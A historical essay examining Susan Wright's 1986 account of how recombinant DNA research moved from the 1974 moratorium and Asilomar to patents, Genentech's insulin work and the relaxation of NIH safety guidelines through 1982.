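# Susan Wright's 1986 article on how recombinant DNA became a commercial technology

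## What Wright argued, and the events behind it

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, published "Recombinant DNA Technology and Its Social Transformation, 1972–1982" in 1986 in *Osiris*, the annual journal of the History of Science Society. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique also called gene splicing. In July 1974 several of the American biologists who had developed the technique asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with it, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. By 1982 companies were building an industry on it. Wright asks how the social position of a research method changed so much in ten years.

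Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, cites her 1986 article as volume 2, pages 303–66. (2016 is the date of the online edition; the newest works she cites there are from 1994.) No open copy of the article seems to exist online, so the best guide to its argument is the book that followed it, *Molecular Politics* (Wright 1994). The book's second chapter is called "The Social Transformation of Recombinant DNA Technology, 1972–1982", which is the article's title with the words in a different order. The chapter begins with hopes for genetic engineering between 1952 and 1970, then covers the first gene-splicing experiments, "visions of a commercial future" in 1974–1976, the entry into business in 1976–1979, and a "cloning gold rush" that lasted until 1982. Its last two headings are "A New Commercial Ethos" and "A Transformation of Interest".

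Wright argues that biologists who had valued gene splicing as a way to study genes acquired a commercial stake in its products, and that the customs of their field changed as they did. She dates the first commercial visions to 1974, the year of the voluntary pause that historians call the moratorium. In her chronology, caution and commercial hopes developed together.

Wright's article in *Osiris* seems to be mainly a history of commercialization, judging by how she divided the subject among her publications, though it may well touch on safety rules too. The common summary of Wright, that policy moved from containing hazards to promoting commerce, probably fits her book better. None of the seven headings in the book's second chapter mentions a safety rule, and everything from chapter 3 onward is about regulation in the United States and Britain. Wright also published a separate paper in 1986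 on how scientists came to agree about the hazards.

Few people dispute the order of events. In 1981 James Watson, co-discoverer of the double helix, and John Tooze published a collection of documents that they described as "a black and white drama in two acts". The first act was the call for a moratorium and the second was a worldwide boom industry. Watson drew a very different lesson from these events than Wright did. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he had campaigned since 1975 against any legislation on the research and regretted having supported the pause at all. The sequence of events was already familiar when Wright wrote about it, and her contribution is her explanation of it.

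### Explaining policy by interests

In her later essay, Wright argues that social interests, rather than technical answers, settled the issues that gene splicing raised. These were the interests of national governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public. Her reasoning is roughly that scientists could not say in 1974 how dangerous the altered organisms were, and much of that uncertainty remained in 1982. Evidence compatible with several policies cannot explain why a government chose one of them, so the historian must ask who had power, what they wanted, and who got to define the problem.

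The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that the uncertainty persisted. If biologists had learned enough by the late 1970s to justify looser rules on the merits, interests explain less of the change. Even if it did persist, that shows only that interests could have shaped the rules. Showing that they did requires documents, and Wright had an unusually good supply. She used archives, government records and interviews with executives, politicians, scientists and trade unionists in the United States and Britain. Her sources include minutes of meetings between the US health department and the drug manufacturers' association, an internal memorandum from the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries, and the telephone log of a biologist, Harlyn Halvorson.

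Wright interprets this material using two bodies of theory. The first is the criticism of pluralism, the view of American politics that the political scientist Robert Dahl set out in *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl looked at who got their way in open decisions and found that no single group always won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also exercise power by keeping a matter from coming up for decision, and Steven Lukes added that the powerful can shape what other people want. The second comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that ways of speaking about a subject are a form of power because they determine what counts as a sensible question and who counts as an expert. On this view, a group of biologists can avoid public control of their research without defeating a proposal for it, if they get everyone to discuss the research as a matter of laboratory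 safety.

Combining the two approaches lets Wright follow a single committee meeting closely without losing sight of the economy around it, which few studies of science policy had managed. But the approaches are hard to reconcile. An analyst of interests starts with groups that already know what they want and asks which of them prevailed. Foucault's approach rejects that starting point, because ways of speaking help to form the groups and their wants. In a 1981 exchange that Wright cites, the sociologist Steve Woolgar made a related objection, that scholars who explain science by interests tend to treat the interests as given, when these need explaining too. Wright's own phrase "a transformation of interest" makes the objection rather pressing. If the interests of biologists changed during the decade, the history has to explain what changed them, whether money, a demonstration that the method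 worked, the political climate or something else.

### How gene splicing works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford University geneticist and one of the method's inventors, describes the new procedure in *The Manipulation of Genes* as a combination of separate biochemical and biological manipulations, which independent discoveries of the late 1960s and early 1970s had made possible. The procedure has four basic steps.

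1. **Cut.** A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence of letters occurs. According to *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research*, Hamilton Smith isolated the first one that cuts at a specific site in 1970. The enzyme most important to this history, EcoRI, cuts the two strands of the double helix at slightly different places, so that each piece ends in a short single-stranded tail.
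2. **Join.** Any two pieces that EcoRI has cut have matching tails, whatever organisms they come from, and the tails stick to each other. A second enzyme, DNA ligase, which four laboratories discovered in 1967, seals the joint.
3. **Insert.** One of the two pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. Researchers treat bacteria with a calcium solution, and a few of the cells take up the combined ring. If the plasmid carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, a dose of that antibiotic kills all the other cells.
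4. **Copy.** Each surviving cell divides again and again into a colony, a clone, in which every cell carries the same foreign piece. If the bacteria can also read the foreign gene, they make its protein.

The last step explains both the fear and the commercial interest, because a bacterium that multiplies by itself can make a product cheaply but might also escape and keep multiplying. People saw the industrial use early. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes a proposal that Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, wrote for an examination in November 1969, before anyone had spliced a gene. Lobban eventually wanted a collection of bacteria that would make the products of genes from higher organisms, including human hormones. His 1972 dissertation added that bacteria with mammalian genes might supply such a product far more conveniently than mammalian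 cells could. The wider public was also hearing about genetic engineering, often in dark terms. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a magazine for doctors that reassured its readers in May 1973 with the promise of "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". The transformation that Wright describes must therefore have been a change in who cared about industrial use and how much.

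### The SV40 experiment

The safety controversy began with another Stanford student, Janet Mertz, who joined the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory in December 1970. She planned to attach DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, to a plasmid and grow the combination in *Escherichia coli*, a common bacterium. This would give her many copies of the virus's genes, so she could study how they work in mammalian cells and what part they play in cancer.

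In June 1971 she took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and told the class about the plan. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and if a strain with tumour-virus genes escaped, it might settle in people and spread a cancer-causing gene from one to the next. Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg at first saw no real danger.

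Mertz had not taken that risk seriously before, but Yi shows that she also had a different doubt. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had attended a class by the biologist Ethan Signer, who worried about eugenic and military uses and wanted a public discussion of who would decide how to apply gene manipulation, and to whom. She recalled thinking that "we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". Pollack's worry about an accident and Signer's about the purpose of the work were both present in 1971, but the conferences that followed dealt almost entirely with accidents.

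Mertz gave up the plan. Her colleague David Jackson did join SV40 to a plasmid in October 1971, making the first DNA molecule from two unrelated species. That winter, after talking to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg decided that nobody in the laboratory would put it into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered that EcoRI leaves matching tails on the DNA it cuts, which made the laborious work of joining DNA easy. When she presented the result that August, somebody asked whether she had put her new SV40 molecules into *E. coli*, and she answered that she had destroyed them in a steam sterilizer.

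Berg convened a first meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in January 1973, on the dangers of work with tumour viruses. He told the participants that failing to make a serious effort to define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette" with other people's welfare as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale thought the precautions might do more harm than good, and argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for a cure for cancer. Neither man had figures to support his position. Berg then had his staff tested for antibodies to the tumour virus SV40, and all of them had some, which showed that the virus had been getting into the people who handled it. None of them was ill, but a tumour can take decades to appear.

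Berg's restraint left the next step to others, who took it within two years. Cohen and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with plasmids and antibiotic resistance and did not need tumour viruses. By March 1973 they had spliced two plasmids together and grown the result in *E. coli*. Then John Morrow, also a student of Berg's, brought them some purified frog DNA, which he thought much less likely to raise safety concerns. By October the three had shown that bacteria would copy it and begin to transcribe it. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset because, as Yi notes, his own group had lost priority in gene cloning.

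### The moratorium

Boyer announced the first of these results at a scientific meeting in June 1973, although Cohen had wanted to keep them quiet until publication. Some attendees were uneasy at how easy it had become to give bacteria new genes. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel. The Academy put Berg in charge of the panel, which met in April 1974. Its topics included the frog experiment, which had shown that frog genes would grow in a bacterium, as the gene for a toxin presumably would too.

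Its letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- putting genes for antibiotic resistance into species of bacteria that do not already have that resistance;
- linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which is what Mertz had planned to do.

The panel gave a milder warning about experiments that link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It wrote that scientists should not undertake these lightly because many kinds of animal cell contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. The letter, which was not legally binding, also called for an international meeting. Boyer and Cohen signed it, although it asked scientists to hold off on some of the experiments their own method had made possible.

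### The Asilomar conference

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Three working groups had sorted the possible experiments beforehand, one for plasmids, one for animal viruses and one for the DNA of higher organisms. The conference replaced the moratorium with a system that let most work resume, under containment that grew stricter with the estimated hazard. Containment meant keeping the altered organisms from escaping, either by designing the laboratory to hold them in or by using weakened organisms that could not survive outside it. A few kinds of experiment had to wait for better safeguards.

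The gradings were estimates, and some rested on little more than a theory. Participants put DNA from higher organisms among the worst hazards because many of them believed that animal cells carry dormant cancer viruses, as Robert Huebner and George Todaro had proposed in 1969. The make-up of the meeting may have mattered too. Stanley Falkow, who sat in the plasmid group, remembered the virologists dominating the discussion, and complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria. Falkow was not a neutral witness, but Wright's approach would predict a complaint like his, because being in the majority helps when nobody can measure a risk.

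At the opening session David Baltimore, a virologist on the organizing committee, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses of gene splicing. He feared that the ethics and politics of human genetic engineering would obscure the technical discussion. Yi also recounts that the planners considered inviting Signer. When one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research. He received no invitation. However, the programme did include a session on legal and social implications.

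Wright argues that later policy took shape here. The organizers treated the issue as a technical one, which made biomedical researchers the natural people to decide it, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic started from that view. Radical scientists objected on similar grounds at the time. In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, members of a movement that included Signer's group asked how science policy could become "the province of the people".

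Baltimore's narrow agenda can be defended, since he had three and a half days and needed a decision that working biologists would obey. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, judges the pause a success and credits a two-step containment strategy that he argues would not carry over to editing human embryos. If he is right, the agenda suited the problem the organizers had chosen. Leaving out human engineering also did little harm in 1975 because, as Mertz herself had thought, putting DNA into a bacterium was still a long way from changing people's genes. Leaving out commerce mattered more, because it was the only missing subject already under way. Stanford had applied for a patent on the method three months before the conference, and most of the participants did not know it. One of them later lamented that Asilomar "did little or nothing about the broader issues" of what big business would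 do to universities and society.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that local rules on recombinant DNA in the Boston area, which includes Cambridge, Massachusetts, made it possible for commercial biotechnology to operate there and did not hinder the work. The area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world. This finding complicates a contrast that, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, historians have come to draw between Asilomar, which they remember for self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and the public hearings that Cambridge held on the research. The contrast suggests that a more open process would have restrained industry.

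## How biologists acquired a commercial stake

### The Stanford patent

On 20 May 1974, Victor McElheny, a science writer at the *New York Times*, reported the experiment in which John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had got bacteria to copy frog DNA. He described how bacteria carrying animal or human genes might produce large supplies of insulin for diabetics. According to Yi, McElheny heard of the work from David Baltimore, a member of Paul Berg's panel, which had discussed the experiment in April as a reason for concern. McElheny's article did not mention hazards.

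Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing, read about the method and telephoned Cohen. In an oral history recorded in 1995, Cohen (2009), in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, remembers doubting that anyone could patent basic research, especially since nobody had yet shown a commercial use and the method depended on other people's discoveries, such as DNA ligase. Reimers replied that every invention depends on earlier knowledge, and that the legal test was whether the step would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. He also said that companies would use the method for free without a patent, while a patent would bring the university money for research. Cohen discussed it with Boyer and they agreed to go ahead. The patent effort then continued alongside the debate over safety.

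| Date | The patent | The safety debate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1974 | | Berg's panel meets |
| 24 June 1974 | Cohen submits his invention disclosure to Stanford | |
| 26 July 1974 | | *Science* prints the moratorium letter, which Boyer and Cohen have signed |
| November 1974 | Stanford files the application | |
| January 1975 | Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, object | |
| 24–27 February 1975 | | Asilomar conference |
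| 31 March 1975 | The Patent Office accepts most claims on the process | |

The filing date has an innocent explanation, since an American inventor had one year from publication to apply and the first gene-cloning paper had appeared in November 1973. The patent did not strictly contradict the letter either, because the letter covered only certain experiments. But within five weeks Cohen had both claimed the method as an invention and asked other scientists to hold back from some of its uses. In February 1975 Reimers wrote to a Stanford administrator about how scientists would perceive a university that filed for a patent while advising them to "go slow".

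The quarrel among the scientists began when Stanford's patent attorney, Bertram Rowland, asked the co-authors of the original papers to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow and Helling refused. Morrow, the first author of the frog paper, asked why he was not a co-inventor and how Cohen and Boyer could patent work that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, had mostly paid for. He also insisted that others be free to do such research "without restraint by your patent". Helling complained about credit, writing that even the narrowest list of inventors had to include himself, Morrow, Ronald Davis and Janet Mertz as well as Boyer.

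By Cohen's account, Rowland based his decision on who had conceived the invention. Cohen and Boyer had thought of it in conversation at a meeting in Hawaii in November 1972, where Stanley Falkow had heard them and their co-authors on the first cloning paper had not been present. This may have been sound patent law, but it did not answer Helling's objection. In Hawaii, Cohen and Boyer had also discussed Mertz and Davis's discovery about EcoRI. Mertz could have tried to clone her own recombinant molecule, but she had destroyed it out of caution and so lost a possible claim to the invention.

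Berg had reservations about patenting any academic work. More immediately, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites, he worried that news of the patent might derail the safety discussions he was organizing. At a meeting in Berg's office, the participants considered abandoning the patent or handing it to an outside body, the Research Corporation. Stanford went ahead, with an assurance from its lawyers that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Helling recalled asking Cohen about the application at Asilomar and getting no answer. Silence may well have protected the safety talks, but it also meant that most participants in the talks could not take the patent into account when they considered whether scientists should write their own rules.

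The patent came up publicly at an MIT symposium in June 1976, where some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control research on gene cloning. He answered that only commercial users would pay, and that Stanford planned to make them promise to follow the NIH guidelines, the safety rules that the NIH was about to issue for research it funded. Those rules would not otherwise bind private companies. However, Stanford had no patent to enforce until 2 December 1980, when the Patent Office issued the first one. University laboratories, where much of the early work took place, would not need a licence. Reimers had conceded to the NIH that "the primary safeguard against misuse" was the conduct of scientists, not patent rights. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technique during the commercial races of the following years.

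Cohen had more influence over who could buy a licence. Stanford usually licensed an invention to a single company, and in 1976 it was considering a short exclusive deal with Genentech, Boyer's new firm. Cohen objected that other companies would use the published method anyway and that scientists would resent the restriction. Stanford eventually sold licences to many companies. Its *OTL overview* puts the income from the patents at $255 million and counts only three big winners among 10,000 inventions.

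### The race to clone insulin

Boyer had been thinking about making human insulin in bacteria since at least 1974. Yi argues that the Patent Office's favourable first decision in March 1975 prompted him to start a company. He founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. The investment firm Kleiner-Perkins put in $100,000, which paid for insulin work in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Boyer invited Cohen to join. Cohen was lobbying against laws on gene splicing and thought that a founder's stake would damage his credibility, so he declined and settled for advising another firm, Cetus. He later said that declining was probably foolish.

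Two academic groups were trying to clone the insulin gene, one led by Howard Goodman and William Rutter at UCSF and the other by Walter Gilbert at Harvard. The NIH guidelines required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, for cloning human insulin DNA, so both groups worked first on the rat insulin gene.

Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher with Goodman, began cloning the rat gene in January 1977. He used the plasmid pBR322, which he got from Boyer's laboratory, to carry the gene into bacteria. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich did not know that he needed both.

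Accounts differ on when the group discovered the mistake. Yi gives 4 February, while Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, gives 1 March. If Yi is right, the researchers kept working with the clones for about a month after discovering the mistake, and in that time showed that one of them contained insulin sequences. Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March on the advice of Rutter, who had consulted the NIH's deputy director. Neither date supports the researchers' claim, reported that October in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error.

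Ullrich then repeated the work with a different plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the breach. The second experiment took only about three weeks, so some people suspected the group had not done it as published. According to Cook-Deegan, the replacement plasmid was less safe than the original. So the group had broken a procedural rule, but nobody seems to have been in danger.

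The breach is good evidence that the scientists were in a hurry, but only weak evidence that money was the reason. A UCSF microbiologist, David Martin, complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab", and an observer who spent some months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Both remarks suggest that competition had weakened respect for the rules. But biologists also race when no money is at stake, as Berg's distress at losing priority in 1973 shows.

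Genentech took another route because Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two scientists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. Biochemists already knew the order of insulin's amino acids, the units of a protein. From that order and the genetic code, they could work out a DNA sequence that would specify the hormone, then assemble it piece by piece. The strictest rules were based on fear of dormant viruses in animal DNA, whereas a synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put there. Riggs later said that the controversy over gene splicing "actually influenced a change in the plan".

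The team first tried the method on somatostatin, a hormone of only 14 amino acids. The bacteria produced it attached to a larger bacterial protein, and the chemists cut it free. Genentech announced the result in December 1977 and had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech. Meanwhile, Gilbert's group ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain, and the breach at UCSF raised doubts about whether the university could patent its clones.

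Yi suggests that without Asilomar, someone else might have won. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the synthetic gene might have been quicker anyway. The restrictions led Genentech to a technique that avoided the feared hazard, and finding a way around them gave the firm a commercial advantage.

### The boom of 1979 to 1982

By the autumn of 1980 four companies, Biogen, Cetus, Genentech and Genex, were together worth more than $500 million on paper, according to Yih's article *Recombinant DNA* (*Science for the People*, 1980). Much of the outside money came from large corporations. International Nickel, a mining company, had helped to set up Biogen in 1978 and owned 23 per cent of it. The drug company Schering-Plough bought another 16 per cent in 1979 and obtained the exclusive right to sell Biogen's interferon, an antiviral protein that many people hoped would treat cancer.

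Genentech first sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980, which *The Beginnings* treats as the public start of the industry. *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft research proposal on the industry's history, reports that the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes, then a Wall Street record. Genentech's insulin, the first recombinant DNA drug, did not reach the market until 1982. Investors in 1980 were paying for an expectation, so neither the share price nor the $500 million measures how much money the firms had received.

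In June 1980, the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a bacterium engineered to break down crude oil was a "manufacture", and that its inventor could therefore patent it. Until then, the Patent Office had held that microorganisms were not patentable. According to the 1993 proposal, 80 new biotechnology firms were founded in the year after the ruling, partly because of it. It is hard to tell how much the ruling contributed, because Genentech's share sale, the first Cohen-Boyer patent and a new patent statute all came within the same twelve months.

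The Bayh-Dole Act of December 1980 let universities and small businesses keep the rights to inventions they had made with federal money. Morrow had already asked in 1975 how this was possible. *Biotechnology and the transformation of vaccine innovation* explains that the NIH had been relaxing its patent policy since the late 1960s, and Stanford filed under that looser policy six years before the Act. Because Congress was generalizing a practice that some universities had already adopted, the Act cannot explain why biologists first took up patenting, though it probably helps explain why so many followed.

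### Whether biologists behaved differently

Wright calls the outcome of these years "a new commercial ethos". Her claim covers biologists' conduct as well as their income, so supporting it requires evidence of what they owned, how they published and what they withheld from each other.

Boyer was a major shareholder in Genentech. Gilbert chaired Biogen's scientific board, whose nine members together held 15 per cent of the company. David Jackson, a former member of Berg's laboratory, headed Genex's scientific board and was about to become a vice president. Berg had opposed Stanford's patent and was still questioning it at a faculty meeting in May 1976, but within a few years he and his colleague Arthur Kornberg helped found DNAX. Cohen says that some of the scientists who had criticized the patent at the MIT symposium also went on to start companies and apply for patents.

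The record on publication is more mixed. In the most famous case, Stanford filed its patent a year after the first paper came out. Cohen says that he would never have delayed a paper for a patent and that the university never asked him to. But when Gilbert and Charles Weissmann of Biogen announced in January 1980 that bacteria had made interferon, Weissmann spoke to the press right after presenting the research to scientists at MIT. Genentech's scientists had reported yields more than 50,000 times higher than Biogen's. An investment service that Yih quotes attributed the publicity to Schering-Plough's need for good news, because the company was about to lose the patent on its most important antibiotic. Yih was a biology student and activist who did not like the industry, but this explanation came from a firm that advised investors.

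Secrecy is the hardest of these to measure. Joshua Lederberg warned at the 1976 faculty meeting that patents would interfere with communication between scientists. Cohen shared the concern once companies began to fund university laboratories, since two groups on the same corridor might depend on rival firms. He says he never saw this interference at Stanford. His interviewer, the historian Sally Smith Hughes, had seen a poster from the early 1980s seeking someone to advise Stanford graduate students who felt industry was using them unfairly, but she did not know how many students felt that way.

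In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a survey in *University/Industry Relationships*. Its contractors had interviewed administrators, faculty and graduate students at six leading universities and representatives of 15 companies. Nearly 85 per cent of those who answered thought ties with industry had not affected how university researchers worked. About the same share of those with an opinion saw no substantial effect on collaboration or the exchange of information. Slightly more than half saw no change in the quality of education, and the rest thought any effect had been an improvement.

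These answers count against the idea that commercial ties simply corrupted biologists, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The Office warned that the sample was not statistically representative. The 1993 proposal attributes the main figure, 85 per cent, to university researchers, but the sample also included company representatives and administrators who had agreements with industry to defend. Most respondents also said that scientists in fast-moving fields collaborated little anyway. If rivalry had already made biologists guarded, commercial ties could have increased secrecy without anyone noticing much difference.

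A larger survey of companies, published in *Science* in January 1986, covered something more concrete, the trade secrets that firms obtained from university research. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, 41 per cent of the biotechnology firms that supported such research had obtained at least one. Companies had spent nearly $121 million on it in 1984. The two surveys are compatible, because a firm could get a secret from one project while most laboratories carried on as before. But a trade secret is something a company keeps from others, and these came from work inside universities. Wright's claim is well supported on ownership and, on this evidence, partly right on secrecy. How far the change had affected ordinary laboratory work by 1982 remains uncertain.

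### Yi's revision

Yi's 2025 article makes it difficult to defend Watson and Tooze's account, in which restraint came first and business second. In 1969, before there were safety rules for such work, Peter Lobban proposed making human hormones in bacteria. The frog experiment of 1974 raised both alarm and commercial hopes within weeks, and it contributed to both the moratorium letter and Stanford's patent. Berg's restraint also affected who profited, because it helped make Cohen and Boyer the legal inventors.

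This corrects the two-act version more than it corrects Wright, who already dated the first commercial visions to 1974–1976. Wright explains the safety rules by the interests of the people who shaped them. The main addition here is that the rules also influenced commercial interests. In the insulin race, the rules came first and Genentech chose its method partly in response to them, so they also influenced the patents that came from that method.

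Yi's work also helps answer the objection that historians who explain events by interests should explain where those interests came from. In *The Recombinant University*, Yi (2015) argues that people at Stanford came to see private ownership of academic research as a way to serve the public. Reimers had persuaded Cohen with an argument of this kind when Cohen expected no personal gain. Boyer needed less persuading because he already had products in mind. Berg's change of attitude is harder to explain. Cohen cites DNAX as proof that attitudes had changed but doesn't say what changed Berg's.

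In the 2025 article, Yi still agrees with Wright that the main concern of leading molecular biologists shifted over the decade from public health to ownership.

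## How the safety rules were loosened, and whether commerce was the cause

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, and spent the next six years relaxing them. Companies were raising money on the promise of gene splicing during the same years, and Wright thinks the two developments were connected. Most of the scientists involved thought the rules were relaxed simply because they had learned that the work was safe.

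### The 1976 guidelines

According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the new rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds of experiment that researchers had to put off:

- splicing DNA from dangerous disease organisms, such as Lassa virus, or from certain tumour viruses;
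- deliberately splicing genes for potent toxins, such as snake venom;
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species;
- giving microbes resistance to a useful drug if they do not acquire it naturally;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA is known to make a harmful product.

All other experiments needed a level of physical and a level of biological containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P3 added safety cabinets and an inward flow of air, and in a P4 laboratory scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, described the bacterium. EK1 was K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a version so weakened that the foreign DNA would survive outside the laboratory no more than once in 100 million. EK3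 required further tests in animals or people, and nobody had yet submitted a strain for it.

The committee matched these levels to hazards it could only estimate. It was most cautious about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing what they contain. It ranked DNA from people and other primates as the most hazardous, because it might carry human viruses or genes that would work in the human body.

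The guidelines also stated that containment should be "set high initially" and lowered only when substantial new information justified it. So the NIH's decision to relax them is not in itself a sign of commercial pressure. The test is whether the NIH had such information before it relaxed them.

The rules applied to the NIH's own laboratories and those it funded, and the agency's main sanction was to withdraw funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted the rules, but a company without NIH money could ignore them.

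### One experiment from 1976 to 1981

The cloning of mammalian DNA in *E. coli* K-12 shows how far the rules were loosened. The table draws on Singer; Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982); and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981).

| Version | Containment for shotgun cloning of mammalian DNA in K-12 | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
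| June 1976 | P3 and EK2; for primates, P4 and EK2 (or P3 and EK3) | Local committee and NIH both review the experiment before it starts |
| December 1978 | Lower levels for K-12 work generally | NIH stops reviewing most experiments in advance |
| January and November 1980 | Lowest levels for most K-12 work | Most K-12 researchers notify only their local committee |
| July 1981 | K-12 work exempt | K-12 work exempt |

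In 1976 a biologist who wanted to clone random pieces of mouse DNA needed a P3 laboratory and one of a few certified weakened strains. By 1981 the same experiment could be done in ordinary E. coli K-12 and was exempt from the guidelines. About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA experiments used K-12, so the exemption covered most work in the field.

Advance review had been of some use. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an application that did not disclose that the DNA came from a species able to make a potent nerve toxin. A member of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the application.

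In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making what remained of the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties. The advisory committee eventually refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The vote is evidence against the view that the controls simply collapsed, but it did not burden industry, because the mandatory rules had never applied to companies. The April 1982 version also opened the way to outdoor releases of altered organisms, which companies wanted. According to Limoges, Anderson and colleagues (1993), in *Les risques associés au largage dans l’environnement d’organismes génétiquement modifiés*, it allowed researchers to carry out these releases if the NIH approved the plan first.

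### Why companies stayed outside the rules

The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, hoped that companies would follow the guidelines voluntarily. Documents that Wright cites show that he met industry representatives on 2 June 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines. In November the *Washington Post* reported that the drug industry was trying to have them changed.

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all private recombinant DNA work and recommended a new statute. Many bills followed. Talbot counts sixteen in 1977 alone (*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*), but Fredrickson counts twelve for the whole Congress of 1977–1978 (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped the research until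 its risks were assessed. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

Fredrickson attributes the bills' failure to lobbying by scientists. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including heavy penalties, and they and their societies then appealed to Congress. Supporters of regulation also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. The outcome suited the drug companies, but in Fredrickson's account academic biologists did much to defeat the bills, in defense of their own laboratories. Fredrickson was hardly neutral, since he did not want the bills revived. Still, his account fits Wright's general claim that interests decided policy better than it fits the narrower claim that commerce did.

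The commercial explanation is stronger for the 1979 decision. At its meeting of 21–23 May, the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for the principle that the guidelines should bind everyone. On 25 May, according to minutes listed in Wright's bibliography, the health department's general counsel met representatives of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, then decided to keep compliance voluntary. The timing suggests that the drug companies changed his mind but does not prove it, and his department had already been developing a voluntary scheme.

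The scheme took effect in January 1980. Companies could register their experiments and safety committees with the NIH, which promised to protect their trade secrets. Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered committees by 1983. Companies also submitted plans to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that made insulin, growth hormone or interferon, and the NIH approved these plans.

Industry had reasons to cooperate, and it did. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a company that ignored the guidelines might lose a lawsuit after an accident, and that bad behaviour might revive the proposed legislation. Drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. But the NIH could not punish companies for breaking the rules, and companies could withhold information they considered trade secrets. The advisory committee began reviewing fermentation plans in September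 1979 but had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was giving its approval without any authority.

This gap lasted beyond the period Wright studied. Limoges and colleagues recount that in May 1984 a judge stopped the University of California from testing an altered bacterium on potato plants. The order did not cover companies. Advanced Genetic Sciences, which was planning a similar test on strawberries, had sent its plan to the NIH anyway, to show good will and try to avoid controversy.

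### The evidence that the hazard was small

Scientists gave a simpler explanation, that the rules were relaxed because experts on infection had finally given their views. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, and that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted people who knew how epidemics start. The problem had already come up at Asilomar, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of the plasmid group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience.

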